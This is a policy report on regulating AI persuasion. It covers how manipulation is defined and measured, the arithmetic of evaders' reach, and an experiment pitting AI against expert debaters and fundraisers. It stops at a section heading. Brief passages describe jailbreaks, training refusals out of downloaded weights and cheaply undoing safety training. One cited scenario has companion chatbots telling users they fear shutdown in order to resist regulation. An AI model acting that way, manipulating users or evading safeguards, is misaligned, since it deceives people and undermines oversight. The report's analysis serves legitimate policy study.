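# Regulating AI persuasion: strict limits, broad permission and what can be enforced

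## What AI persuasion is and who could be made to limit it

AI persuasion happens when an AI system changes what people believe or do through what it says to them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that the best systems are now more persuasive than expert humans in text conversation. Governments and companies have to decide whether to forbid or tightly limit AI persuasion, knowing that some people will evade the limits. The alternative is to let nearly everyone use it and rely on ordinary law, competition and public wariness to contain the damage.

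The definition is broad and does not require intent to persuade. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, left intent out of their definition because a system can convince people of things its designers never planned. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 came to believe that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. The definition also covers much that few people object to, such as a fitness app that persuades its user to go for a morning run. Most proposed rules therefore target something narrower, usually called manipulation.

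### Persuasion and manipulation

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), most of whose authors worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, defines the distinction more fully for AI. A system's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways that degrade the person's own decision-making. The paper acknowledges that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". For example, a fitness coach may cite the medical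 evidence for exercise and shame the client about his weight in the same session.

Suppose a campaign sets up a chatbot to argue for an annual tax on fortunes above £10 million. A retired nurse tells the chatbot that she distrusts new taxes. It gives her an accurate revenue estimate, correctly says she would pay nothing, and asks how long she waited for her last hospital appointment. It leaves out an equally credible estimate that the tax would raise half as much because rich people would move abroad. The chatbot's claims are all true and the nurse can inspect every reason it gives, but its selection of facts pushes her towards supporting the tax, and the question about the hospital may persuade her by making her angry.

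Whether this is manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, sorts the main accounts into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure, and finds serious difficulties with each. If manipulation is hidden influence, the nurse's case depends on whether she knows that a campaign runs the chatbot. If it is trickery, it matters whether she is angrier about waiting times than their relevance to the tax justifies. If it is pressure, the chatbot is probably not manipulating her, since it doesn't nag or threaten her. *The Ethics of Manipulation* also allows that merely selecting accurate facts might be manipulative, in which case many campaign leaflets might be too.

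Human persuasion raises the same problems. The 1964 "Daisy" advertisement showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, to suggest that Barry Goldwater would start a war. It is a common example of political manipulation, but Noggle (2021) observes in *Manipulation in Politics* that it is hard to find anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. Researchers also disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

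This is less of a problem for philosophers than for an inspector reading a transcript, which contains neither the missing estimate nor the campaign's intentions. Rule-makers can turn to things that are easier to check, such as a false statement or a chatbot posing as a human, or they can look at consequences. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish process harm (the attempt to get round someone's reasoning, which they think wrong even when it fails) from outcome harm (a change of belief or behaviour that leaves the person worse off). European Union law, for example, requires actual or likely significant harm. A test of outcomes spares the regulator some of the dispute over definitions, but someone then has to prove the harm and trace it to the conversation. A company checking a model before release has no real-world harm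 to examine yet. It can count how often the model tries manipulative tactics. It can also measure how far the model changes volunteers' beliefs and behaviour, as Akbulut and colleagues did with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but such changes are only a proxy for harm, since it would be unethical to really harm the volunteers.

### What a ten-point shift means

Researchers usually measure persuasion on a scale of agreement. A participant reads a statement, such as "Britain should tax large fortunes every year", and rates her agreement from 0 to 100. She then talks with the persuader and rates the statement again. Other participants, whom the researchers choose at random, have a chat on some neutral subject or no persuasive conversation at all. The effect is a subtraction:

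*effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group*

If the first group ends at 52 and the second at 42, the effect is 10 percentage points. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the researchers can attribute the difference to the persuasion rather than to the day's news or to answering twice.

An average shift of 10 points can mean that everyone moved up by 10, or that a fifth of the group moved by 50 while the rest stayed put, so it is not the same as 10% of people changing their minds. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 becomes a supporter, but someone who moves from 20 to 30 is still an opponent. For this reason, some studies also report the share of initial opponents who end up as supporters, which can be far larger than the average shift from the same conversations. Researchers also use "percentage points" for differences in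 what people do, such as the share who sign a petition, and these figures are not interchangeable with shifts in opinion.

A large shift on the agreement scale is also a poor guide to how many people will turn out or switch sides. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, stress that voters have to receive a message before they can accept it. Experimenters ensure this by paying people to take part, but a campaign has to find its listeners and hold their attention, so its result depends heavily on how many people it reaches. Effects also fade. In one experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. And a changed opinion may not lead to a changed action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues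 (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI conversations could move people to act, but that the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed actions most.

How much a campaign chatbot could affect an election depends heavily on how many people it reaches, as an invented example shows. In a constituency of 100,000 voters, a campaign gets 5,000 of its rival's supporters to talk with its chatbot. The example assumes, generously, that a 10-point shift in opinion makes one in ten of them change sides, and that two fifths of those converts hold firm until polling day. The campaign then gains 200 votes and its rival loses 200, which changes the margin by 400. That would change the result only in a very close seat, but it would do so in many more if the chatbot reached ten times as many people.

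### From the model to the listener

Several parties help produce and deliver a persuasive AI message, and a rule can apply to any of them. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, starts the sequence with chipmakers. Rules at such early stages are too blunt to be much use against persuasion, since the same chip can help write propaganda or a school timetable, so four later stages matter more.

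The developer trains the model. A rule can require it to test how manipulative the model is before release, publish the results, build in refusals, mark the output as machine-made, report incidents, or pay for damage. Regulating the developer is attractive because a fix in the model carries over to the products that other firms build on it. But a developer cannot foresee every conversation, and Curl and Rozenshtein note that the same ability produces fraudulent emails and honest marketing copy. A regulator who wanted to cap that ability would have to decide how much persuasiveness to allow.

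The deployer is whoever puts the model to use, such as a political party with a canvassing chatbot, a charity, or a company that sells an AI companion. Sometimes the deployer is also the developer, as with OpenAI and ChatGPT. Deployers know their audience and their purpose, so the law can give them specific duties. It can require them to tell people that they are talking to a machine and who is paying for it, to keep transcripts, or to stay away from children, and it can make them liable for false claims. A 2025 California statute, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing as a defense that the AI acted on its own. Legislatures can also ban a particular use, as Illinois did with AI therapy chatbots. These rules bind only deployers whom a court can find, so they won't stop a foreign intelligence service with a thousand fake accounts.

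The law can also require the platform that carries the message, such as a social network or a messaging app, to label AI-generated posts, hunt for networks of fake accounts, or open its recommendation system to scrutiny. Even if every earlier rule fails, an influence operation (an organised effort to sway a public while hiding who is behind it) still needs a way to reach that public. But Meta describes handling hundreds of billions of pieces of content in a single quarter, so even a tiny error rate would affect millions of posts, and a platform often cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote one. Users could be required to declare AI content, but those who intend to deceive are the least likely to comply. In the United States, constitutional protection of free speech also limits what a legislature may order a platform to remove or label. And where people talk to a chatbot on its maker's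 own website, there is no separate platform to regulate.

The last party a rule could address is the person who receives the message. A rule can sensibly demand very little of her, but it can give her a right to know that she is talking to a machine, a way to complain or sue, and perhaps some education in how such systems persuade. Her duties start when she becomes a speaker herself, for example by reposting a fabricated quotation, and defamation law may already apply there. Remedies at this stage come after the harm, and although damages may compensate a defrauded pensioner, they cannot undo the effect of persuasion on an election.

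### Weights, safeguards and the ways around a limit

Rules for developers assume that the developer keeps some control over its model. How much depends on who holds the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights are stored as a large file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and alter it by training it further. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its servers, where customers send text in and get text back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download.

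Safeguards are the measures a provider uses to try to stop misuse. Typically, the provider trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and monitors accounts for signs of abuse. Only the trained refusals are part of the model's weights. The filters and monitoring run on the provider's own systems, so a copy of the weights doesn't include them, and someone who has a copy can train the refusals away. A jailbreak, which is a cruder method, is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as a request for forbidden propaganda presented as a speech in a play.

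The simplest way for someone to evade a restriction on persuasive AI, whether a lone fraudster or a state, is to download an open model. Many small ones will run on a laptop, according to 2025 work by Hackenburg and colleagues. In 2023, Burtell and Woodside put the cost of renting hardware for a much larger model, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, at under $20 an hour. Running a downloaded model requires no account that a company could close, and a later ban on publishing weights would not delete the copies people already have.

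Stealing the weights of a closed model could give the evader a more capable one, but it requires breaking into a company with strong reasons to guard them. One theft may serve many evaders because, as Burtell and Woodside point out, stolen weights can be copied, unlike stolen centrifuges or uranium ore.

People can jailbreak a hosted model without stealing it or buying special hardware. But they have to do so on the company's systems, where staff may notice, block the method, close the account and keep the records. Often they don't need a jailbreak at all. A request for a warm, well-sourced case for the wealth tax looks the same whether it comes from a party volunteer or from someone running fifty false identities, so a filter that blocked the second would also block the first.

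When someone uses an open or stolen model, the developer can no longer limit that use. The platform still can, and any law that applies to the evader personally can still be enforced if someone can identify him.

### Between restriction and broad permission

In this report, restriction means a policy that forbids or tightly limits building, offering or using AI to persuade. Broad permission means letting nearly everyone use AI to persuade, subject to general laws such as those on fraud and defamation. Almost everyone's view falls somewhere between these two extremes.

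A total ban on AI persuasion would be difficult even to write. Almost anything can persuade somebody of something, as Burtell and Woodside point out, so a ban would have to cover a large part of all AI or leave wide loopholes. A narrower law might reserve the most persuasive systems for licensed users, or forbid political chatbots in the last weeks of a campaign. It might also prohibit persuasion post-training, in which developers make a model more persuasive by training it further or by selecting among its possible replies.

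Disclosure rules fall nearer the middle. They leave the persuasion legal and require only that the listener know a machine is talking or who pays for it. A duty of truthfulness goes further, and its effect depends heavily on how it is drafted. Burtell and Woodside borrow a distinction between a narrow duty, not to state falsehoods that the system could feasibly have recognised as false, and a broad one, which also forbids misleading people with true statements. The chatbot that talked to the nurse would meet the narrow duty but might well breach the broad one.

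Broad permission has a drafting problem too. Legislators wrote the general law with human persuaders in mind, so a government that chose broad permission could still have to rewrite parts of its advertising law. For example, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, does not evaluate "puffery", such as a boast that something is the best product ever, presumably because customers recognise a sales pitch. Burtell and Woodside doubt that customers would discount the same boast from an AI personal assistant they had come to trust.

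A government can fund defences against persuasion whether it limits persuasive models strictly or permits them broadly. Curl and Rozenshtein borrow a distinction from Vitalik Buterin, a writer on technology, between armouring the sheep and defanging the wolves. Public education and tools that spot fake accounts armour the sheep, while limits on persuasive models defang the wolves. The choice about the models also affects who holds power over them. Enforcing a strict limit usually concentrates authority, or the models themselves, in a few hands. Open models spread the ability to persuade more widely and leave the enforcer with many more people to watch.

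## The argument that limits favour those who break them

A strict limit on AI persuasion may help the people who ignore it. Suppose a country bans campaign chatbots before an election. Its parties switch theirs off, while a foreign intelligence service that wants one of them to lose keeps its own running. The case against strict limits generalises from examples like this, and it has four steps:

1. Limits bind people who obey the law and leave evaders, who use persuasive AI in breach of a restriction, largely free.
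2. Evaders can still get AI that persuades well.
3. Persuasion is a contest, so what one side gains another loses.
4. Limits therefore shift the contest towards evaders.

People who make this argument often have dangers other than persuasion in mind. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to "nonproliferation", their term for policies that try to keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licences to build models or bans on publishing weights. They point out that malicious actors can simply ignore a licensing requirement, but their main examples are phishing, hacking and bioweapons. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a rebuttal, calls their view of AI as merely a new tool deeply wrong, but shares their worry that the West will slow its own defences while its adversaries speed up their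 attacks.

Lukas Finnveden comes closer to persuasion in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay on how AI will affect what people know and believe. If AI becomes powerful enough at this kind of work, he writes, it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get it at about the same time, so that they can check one another. He does not advocate broad permission, since he also wants some laws on how AI communicates.

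### Who a limit binds

Many of those who might break the limits have more to lose than a foreign intelligence service does. A political consultancy has an office, a bank account and clients who dislike scandal, so a large enough fine may well deter it.

Experience with other restrictions shows that people get round them, but not how many do. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access to AI models tends to push their use into places with less oversight, unless people have a supervised way to get them. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia AI chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before American prosecutors broke it up. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were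 using prohibited AI tools. But the survey counts a firm where one employee in a thousand disobeys the same as a firm where everyone does. Neither figure concerns persuasion or shows how much use the restrictions prevented.

Displacement also makes evaders harder to see, because someone who switches from a hosted chatbot to a downloaded model no longer leaves records with a provider. Gomes thinks restrictions would keep more people in view if they came with an approved alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored service. For campaigns, that might be a licensed canvassing chatbot that stores its transcripts. Gomes accepts that people who want to escape oversight would still leave, and these people matter most here. Gomes prefers to let weights circulate and to build checks into the chips that run them. Such checks might catch a large unapproved training run, but they would probably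 miss a small model generating political arguments on a laptop.

How much a limit burdens law-abiding people depends on what it forbids. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan object that limits on what AI companies can release burden the makers of a tool instead of the people who misuse it. They cite a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. The first draft would have criminalized distributing any information about bomb-making on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions.

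A persuasion law could be narrow in the same way. If it banned fake identities and hidden sponsors, honest campaigns would give up very little by obeying it, so evaders would gain little advantage over them. The evasion argument is strongest against rules that make honest people give up something useful.

### What evaders can still get

People who evade limits can still get capable models. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most capable ones. Gomes reports that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Safeguards do little to stop evaders. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own service to undo a closed model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

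By contrast, McKenna (2025), a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, stresses in *Sophistry on steroids* that designing and operating a large language model takes so much money, infrastructure and skill that only a handful of companies can do it at the highest level. That is a fair description of building a model, but an evader only has to download one. He does depend on somebody continuing to publish good models, so a government that could get the few leading publishers to stop would leave him with ageing copies.

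That may not hurt the evader much. In cybersecurity, a delay of a few months is valuable because defenders can use it to repair their software, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access might help there in the short run. But no similar repair can protect voters from persuasion. And if last year's free model already persuades as well as a good canvasser, keeping this year's model from the evader only slightly reduces his advantage.

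### Where persuasion is a contest

Some writers think belief in general is a contest, as elections are. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes (2021) observes that religions and political movements already compete, and that the ones which push hardest to spread themselves tend to grow. At present they pass rather unreliably from parent to child and from friend to friend, and it helps an idea somewhat to be true. Barnes fears that highly persuasive AI would pass ideas on more reliably and make their truth matter less. A reader's comment below the essay compares human populations to territory, which ideologies with the newest tools for propaganda and censorship take from ideologies without them. On this view, it would be reckless for moderate movements to give up persuasive AI, since a movement that cares above all about expansion is also likely to evade the limits.

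Much harmful persuasion involves no honest rival. If a chatbot talks a widower into sending his savings to a fraudster, nobody honest was competing for the money. A ban on such chatbots may fail to stop the fraudster, but it can't put an honest rival at a disadvantage. A limit also changes little between rivals who both obey it. Two parties that give up their chatbots are about as evenly matched as before, and both save the expense.

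Defenders also have tools besides persuasion. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders use much the same software to look for weaknesses, so limiting that software weakens both. But a ban on campaign chatbots leaves a platform free to use AI to look for networks of fake accounts. A cap on what models can do would be riskier, because restricting offensive capabilities may degrade beneficial ones too, as Curl and Rozenshtein warn. For instance, a model that understands how propaganda works is probably better at spotting it.

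### Reach and power in a worked example

Even if evaders exist, have good models and compete with honest persuaders, they won't necessarily come out ahead. The arithmetic below uses illustrative numbers to show how the parts of the argument fit together.

A complying side has given up AI and moves each person it reaches by *h* points on the 0 to 100 agreement scale. Unrestricted AI would move each person by *a* points. The evader has a weaker model that keeps a fraction *e* of that power, so it moves each person by *ea*. It starts with *r* times the complying side's reach, and enforcement, such as the removal of fake accounts, takes away a fraction *d* of that. Multiplying reach by movement, the evader has the edge when:

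*r(1 − d)ea > h*

Let *h* be 8, *a* be 13 and *e* be 0.75, so that the evader's chatbot moves people by 9.75 points. If both sides start with equal reach, enforcement must remove about 18% of the evader's audience to erase the evader's edge, because 82% of 9.75 is about 8. If the evader starts with ten times the reach, enforcement must remove about 92%. The table gives the share for other cases.

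| Evader's starting reach | Evader keeps all of AI's power | Evader keeps three quarters | Evader keeps half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 38% | 18% | None |
| Twice | 69% | 59% | 38% |
| Five times | 88% | 84% | 75% |
| Ten times | 94% | 92% | 88% |

Reach matters more than power per conversation because, although doubling either has the same effect in the formula, reach can grow much further. People resist persuasion and the scale stops at 100, whereas an evader can cheaply hold ten times as many conversations by renting more computers and opening more accounts. Halving the power of the evader's model would be a considerable achievement for any restriction, but against an evader with ten times the reach, it would lower the enforcement burden only from 94% to 88%. Even if the chatbot were no more persuasive than the human canvassers, enforcement would have to cut off 90% of such an audience.

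Several writers reached a similar view without doing the arithmetic. McKenna worries more about the quantity of AI persuasion than its quality. Lin, in a policy brief for Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, notes that chatbots can canvass millions of voters at once for relatively little money. Barnes sees personal attention as the scarce resource, so reach also depends on time spent with each person. She thinks friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than canvassers do, and an AI companion could supply that kind of contact for hours a day.

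By the same calculation, if the complying side may use AI but talks to no more people than before, enforcement must still cut the audience of an evader with ten times the reach by about 87%, instead of 92%, to remove the evader's advantage. If AI also gives the complying side ten times the reach, the evader has no advantage even without enforcement. So permission helps mainly when it lets honest persuaders talk to many more people, and a ban that confines them to human canvassers may itself create much of the gap. Some of the gap would remain, though, because an honest campaign wouldn't run thousands of fake accounts even if chatbots were legal.

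### Permission between unequal rivals

Permission also changes the contest between people who obey the law. Suppose one party reaches 20,000 voters and its rival reaches 10,000. If both use human canvassers who move each voter by 8 points, the larger party leads by 80,000 points in total. If both switch to AI and move each voter by 13 points, the lead grows to 130,000. The larger party still has twice its rival's total effect, but its lead is more than 60% greater. Permission puts rivals on an equal footing only when they already have similar resources. AI might make their resources more similar by doing canvassing that a small party could never recruit enough people to do, or the richer party might buy more of everything.

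This arithmetic is crude. It gives a voter's tenth message the same weight as the first, although hearing the same case again probably has less effect. A much larger audience also includes many people who were never likely to listen, so the benefit of reach is smaller than the table suggests, perhaps much smaller. False claims count the same as true ones, although an evader may gain by lying until someone exposes him, and people who believe a lie are worse off even if neither side ends up ahead. The example also has only two sides, while real voters hear from parties, newspapers and relatives, whose efforts may partly cancel out.

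McKenna's main fear is of inequality among many such voices. In what he calls the "marketplace of arguments", newspapers, think tanks, universities and ordinary people supply the arguments a society uses to discuss its problems. Ideally the supply would be roughly representative and include the main arguments on each side. The time it takes to compose and publish an argument limits how much anyone can supply, but AI removes most of that limit for those who control it. McKenna sets aside liars and trolls. Even if the owners of AI offered only real arguments for conclusions they believed, he argues, a very small number of companies could determine which arguments people usually encounter. When he wrote, the evidence suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people, and he doubted that it would ever be much more so. Later experiments have undercut that doubt, but his argument doesn't depend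 on AI being more persuasive than people.

Market concentration is a problem for broad permission, which relies on competition. It is also a problem for strict licensing, which could leave even fewer suppliers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect nonproliferation to have this effect. Open models are the obvious remedy, but people who want to evade the limits download them too.

Even a competitive market might not favour the truth. A developer who wants a persuasive system can ask people whether it persuaded them, as Barnes points out, but one who wants correct explanations needs experts to check them. Finnveden therefore suggests that developers work on "asymmetric persuasion", the gap between how well AI persuades people of true things and how well it persuades them of anything. If the gap became wide enough, an evader with a false message would be at a disadvantage even with the best model. That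 would ease the dilemma considerably, at least where someone can establish what is true, but it would not stop an evader from making accurate claims under a fake identity.

Finnveden's legal proposals fall between restriction and permission. He would consider forbidding anyone to pay for favourable treatment by another company's chatbot, and forbidding AI systems to tell different audiences directly contradictory things. In an earlier essay, *Project ideas*, he singles out content that an AI produces in real time and a political campaign pays for. The law might require a campaign's chatbot to cite a source for every claim, or to take the same positions with every user. If this makes campaign chatbots less engaging, he thinks that is plausibly a good thing.

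An evader would ignore all of these rules, but the honest side would keep most of its persuasive power. If citing sources reduced the honest side's effect from 13 points to 11, it would still be larger than the evader's 9.75 points with the same number of people reached.

Rules that depend on truth are harder to defend. McKenna imagines health officials using AI to promote a new vaccine under agreed conditions, such as true claims and balanced arguments. People who distrust the vaccine will deny that the officials have met the conditions, and the rule will become another source of dispute. Finnveden similarly worries that a ban on blatant falsehoods, though possibly useful, could become a tool for pushing political agendas.

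### Resilience and its limits

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, which means preparing society to withstand misuse and recover from it. For example, a model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's, so they would rather strengthen later defences against phishing, such as email filters, browsers that block malicious websites, and staff training.

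Political persuasion is harder to catch at that later stage. A phishing email works only if its victim opens a malicious link or gives up a password, and software can watch for that. A voter who changes her mind after a conversation has done nothing a filter could block. Platforms can look for the fake accounts behind an influence operation, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI can help them, but looking for fake accounts won't catch a persuader who uses his own name.

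Their account of competition is also less reassuring about persuasion than about other uses of AI. They argue that safer self-driving car companies have done better, and that regulators helped a little. They contrast this with social media, where market forces arguably failed to align companies' revenue with the public good and researchers still dispute which harms the products caused. AI persuasion looks more like social media, because it is much harder to trace a changed mind to a product than to trace a car crash to one.

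Barnes considered four responses in 2021 and had little hope for two of them. Developers could avoid building highly persuasive AI, but she thought this would be hard given the excitement about building powerful systems. People could learn critical thinking or use tools to check whether they were talking to a human, but she doubted that this would keep up with better AI. She had more hope for methods of telling manipulative systems from informative ones, so that society could ban or label the manipulative ones, and for AI filters that individuals could use to screen what they read. She also recommended that AI companies prohibit persuasive uses of their products. Because her position combines restriction with defence, people would still have their filters if evaders ignored a ban.

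A serious risk of permitting AI persuasion now and restricting it later if it goes badly is that the restrictions will come too late. Barnes suspects there is a point of no return, after which whoever controls the most persuasive systems can turn any attempt to check AI's truthfulness to their own purposes. In one of her scenarios, companies facing regulation use their companion chatbots to win sympathy from users, who hear that their companion is afraid of being shut down. Good filters would have to be widely used and trusted before that point.

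Filters have problems of their own. Finnveden notes that defending against manipulation might be harder than manipulating. He also worries that people will tell their AI assistants to shield them from views they now find reprehensible, and so lose the chance to change their minds about any that are correct.

Resilience has a political weakness too, which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. It requires legislatures to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, which they think the American federal government is not known for doing well. A restriction can be much simpler to adopt, since a government may only need to give orders to a few companies. A country that rejects limits in favour of resilience is therefore in real danger of ending up with neither. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a country relying on limits will suffer more when those limits fail, for example because a breakthrough makes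 capable models cheap to train.

### The facts that would decide the argument

Much of this disagreement is about facts that researchers can at least partly measure:

- **How much persuasive power can an evader keep?** If a downloaded or stolen model is nearly as persuasive as the best hosted one, limits on developers do little to weaken the evader.
- **How much of his reach can others take away?** Removing a fifth of an evader's audience might be enough if he started level, but platforms would have to find nearly all of it if he started with ten times the reach.
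- **What does a rule cost the people who obey it?** A ban may return them to human canvassing, while a duty to disclose who is speaking may cost them almost nothing.
- **Can honest persuaders undo the damage by answering?** The case for arming them is much weaker if a counter-argument reaches few of the people whom the evader misled, or fails to change their minds back.
- **Does AI narrow the gap between rich and poor campaigns?** If the better-funded side also gets most of the new reach, broad permission protects voters from outside evaders at the price of strengthening whoever was already ahead.

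## AI against expert debaters and fundraisers, with and without a speed limit

Hackenburg and colleagues matched AI systems against experts and got results close to the invented numbers in the worked example, where a human canvasser moved each person by 8 points and an unrestricted AI by 13. In the study, professional canvassers moved people by 6.9 points on average, and the AI beat them by another 5.9. The study also in effect tested a possible rule, a speed limit for persuasive AI. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, its lead over trained debaters disappeared.

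### How the contest worked

The study consists of four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations, 6,923 listeners and 295 human persuaders. The researchers preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting any data so that they could not quietly choose the most favorable analysis afterwards.

The listeners came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and earned about £12 an hour. In the first three experiments, the researchers used the usual 0 to 100 scale to measure shifts in opinion on British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. Software randomly assigned each listener to a human persuader, an AI persuader or the control group. Nobody told listeners whether their partner was human. Each pair took turns typing, for at most ten turns, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

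The AI persuaders were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers told them to persuade by supplying information, the strategy that had worked best in a 2025 study.

In the first experiment, the AI beat all three classes of human opponent. Random laypeople were ordinary Prolific members, and selected laypeople had won a four-round online persuasion tournament. The elite debaters had competed at world championship level. They chose their issues, researched them in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses. They also each held about five practice conversations with real listeners, but did not learn how persuasive they had been.

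For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back and received a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point in an old transcript. Coaching narrowed the gap, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

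Debaters usually perform for judges, so the third experiment used people who persuade strangers for a living: 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. A typical canvasser had held around 10,000 conversations in their career. They earned £140 an hour, had a week to prepare and competed for the same prizes as the tournament winners. The AI beat them by 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5), a lead very unlikely to be due to chance.

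The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. The researchers chose a task that suited the canvassers, whose firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Each listener talked with one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers or with Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers told the AI to explain what a donation achieves in practice, because their earlier work had found that giving people more and more information changes their actions less than their opinions.

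In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, the canvassers raised an extra 6.4p per listener compared with the control group, and the AI raised an extra 17.2p. In the revised version, from November, the AI's effect was more than three times the canvassers'. More people gave after talking with the AI, and those who gave donated more. Listeners also rated the AI above the canvassers on six fundraising techniques that nobody had told it to use, such as helping people plan how they would give.

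### Slowing the AI down

The second experiment included a speed limit. The researchers held the AI to the elite debaters' averages from earlier conversations, which were 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply.

Speed was the easy part. The chat platform held back each reply for a time drawn at random around the 92-second target, so the model's cooperation was unnecessary. Length was harder, because the models followed word limits only loosely. Some kept running over and others kept falling short. The researchers therefore gave up on controlling each message and corrected the average instead, by setting each model a new target every day:

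*today's target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)*

*E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. Its new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. If it averages 45 words over the remaining conversations, its overall average will be 51.

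Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0.

The most likely reason is that the AI could no longer give as many facts. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no statistically clear difference between AI and humans. Listeners' ratings also fit this explanation. The limits lowered ratings of argument strength and of how much listeners had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood by only about half as much.

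This evidence is good but indirect, because no one varied the number of facts while holding everything else constant. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so legislators can't use it to predict the effect of limiting only one of them.

The chat interface may have exaggerated the difference in speed too. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep the human persuaders from using AI-written text, and those persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. A real canvasser with a file of prepared paragraphs could send facts faster. If information drives persuasion, a campaign without AI could make up some of the difference by giving its volunteers such a file, and campaigns would then lose less by obeying a ban on chatbots.

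### A speed limit as law

With the speed limit, the AI tied with coached championship debaters, which is still a high standard. If the AI's effect was about 13 points and the limit removed about 4, the slowed AI's effect would have been about 9 points, still above the professional canvassers' 6.9. This comparison across separate experiments is rough, but it suggests that a legally slowed chatbot would be more persuasive than a campaign's usual volunteers.

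A company that hosts a model could enforce the limit fairly easily. It controls the software between the model and the user, so it can delay replies and cut them off at a set length. Deciding which conversations to slow is harder. If the limit applied to everything, a 300-word answer to the retired nurse's question about her pension would arrive in six messages over about nine minutes. Programmers and students would fare worse. If the limit applied only to persuasion, the company would have to recognise persuasion, which it often can't do from the request alone. A rule for declared campaign chatbots avoids this problem, because the campaign has already said what the chatbot is for.

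Even there, cutting 37 claims to 12 means the voter hears fewer true claims as well as fewer false ones, and the listeners noticed that they were learning less.

A speed limit wouldn't affect an evader who runs a downloaded model. The delay, like a provider's filters, isn't in the weights, so he doesn't have to add one. If the developer had trained the model to prefer short replies, an instruction to write at length might be enough to override that.

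The remaining option is for messaging apps to delay and shorten the messages they deliver. An app could do this without knowing which model wrote a message, so it would also work on models run by people evading the limit. But the app would have to either slow down everyone, including people texting their families, or first identify which senders are machines. If it can identify an evader's fake accounts, closing them is a better remedy than slowing them down.

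The experiment also stopped conversations after ten turns, so a slowed AI could not make up for short messages by sending more of them. In a longer chat outside the experiment, it could eventually make its 37 claims. A legal limit would have to cover the whole conversation, or perhaps a whole day, and someone would have to count across accounts.

Some campaigns already keep their messages short. According to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), the texting company Convos guides its clients' bots to send a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. Convos promises replies within 30 seconds. A word limit would barely affect such a campaign, and its bots probably have less of an advantage over humans than the fast, wordy AI in the experiments.

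The speed limit's main weakness is that it doesn't restrict how many conversations an AI can have. A slowed AI can still talk to 10,000 people at once, and a large enough audience more than makes up for the loss of persuasive power. The speed limit is therefore a reasonable condition for licensing a canvassing chatbot, but it offers little protection against operators who don't seek a licence.

### Who would gain from cheap advocacy

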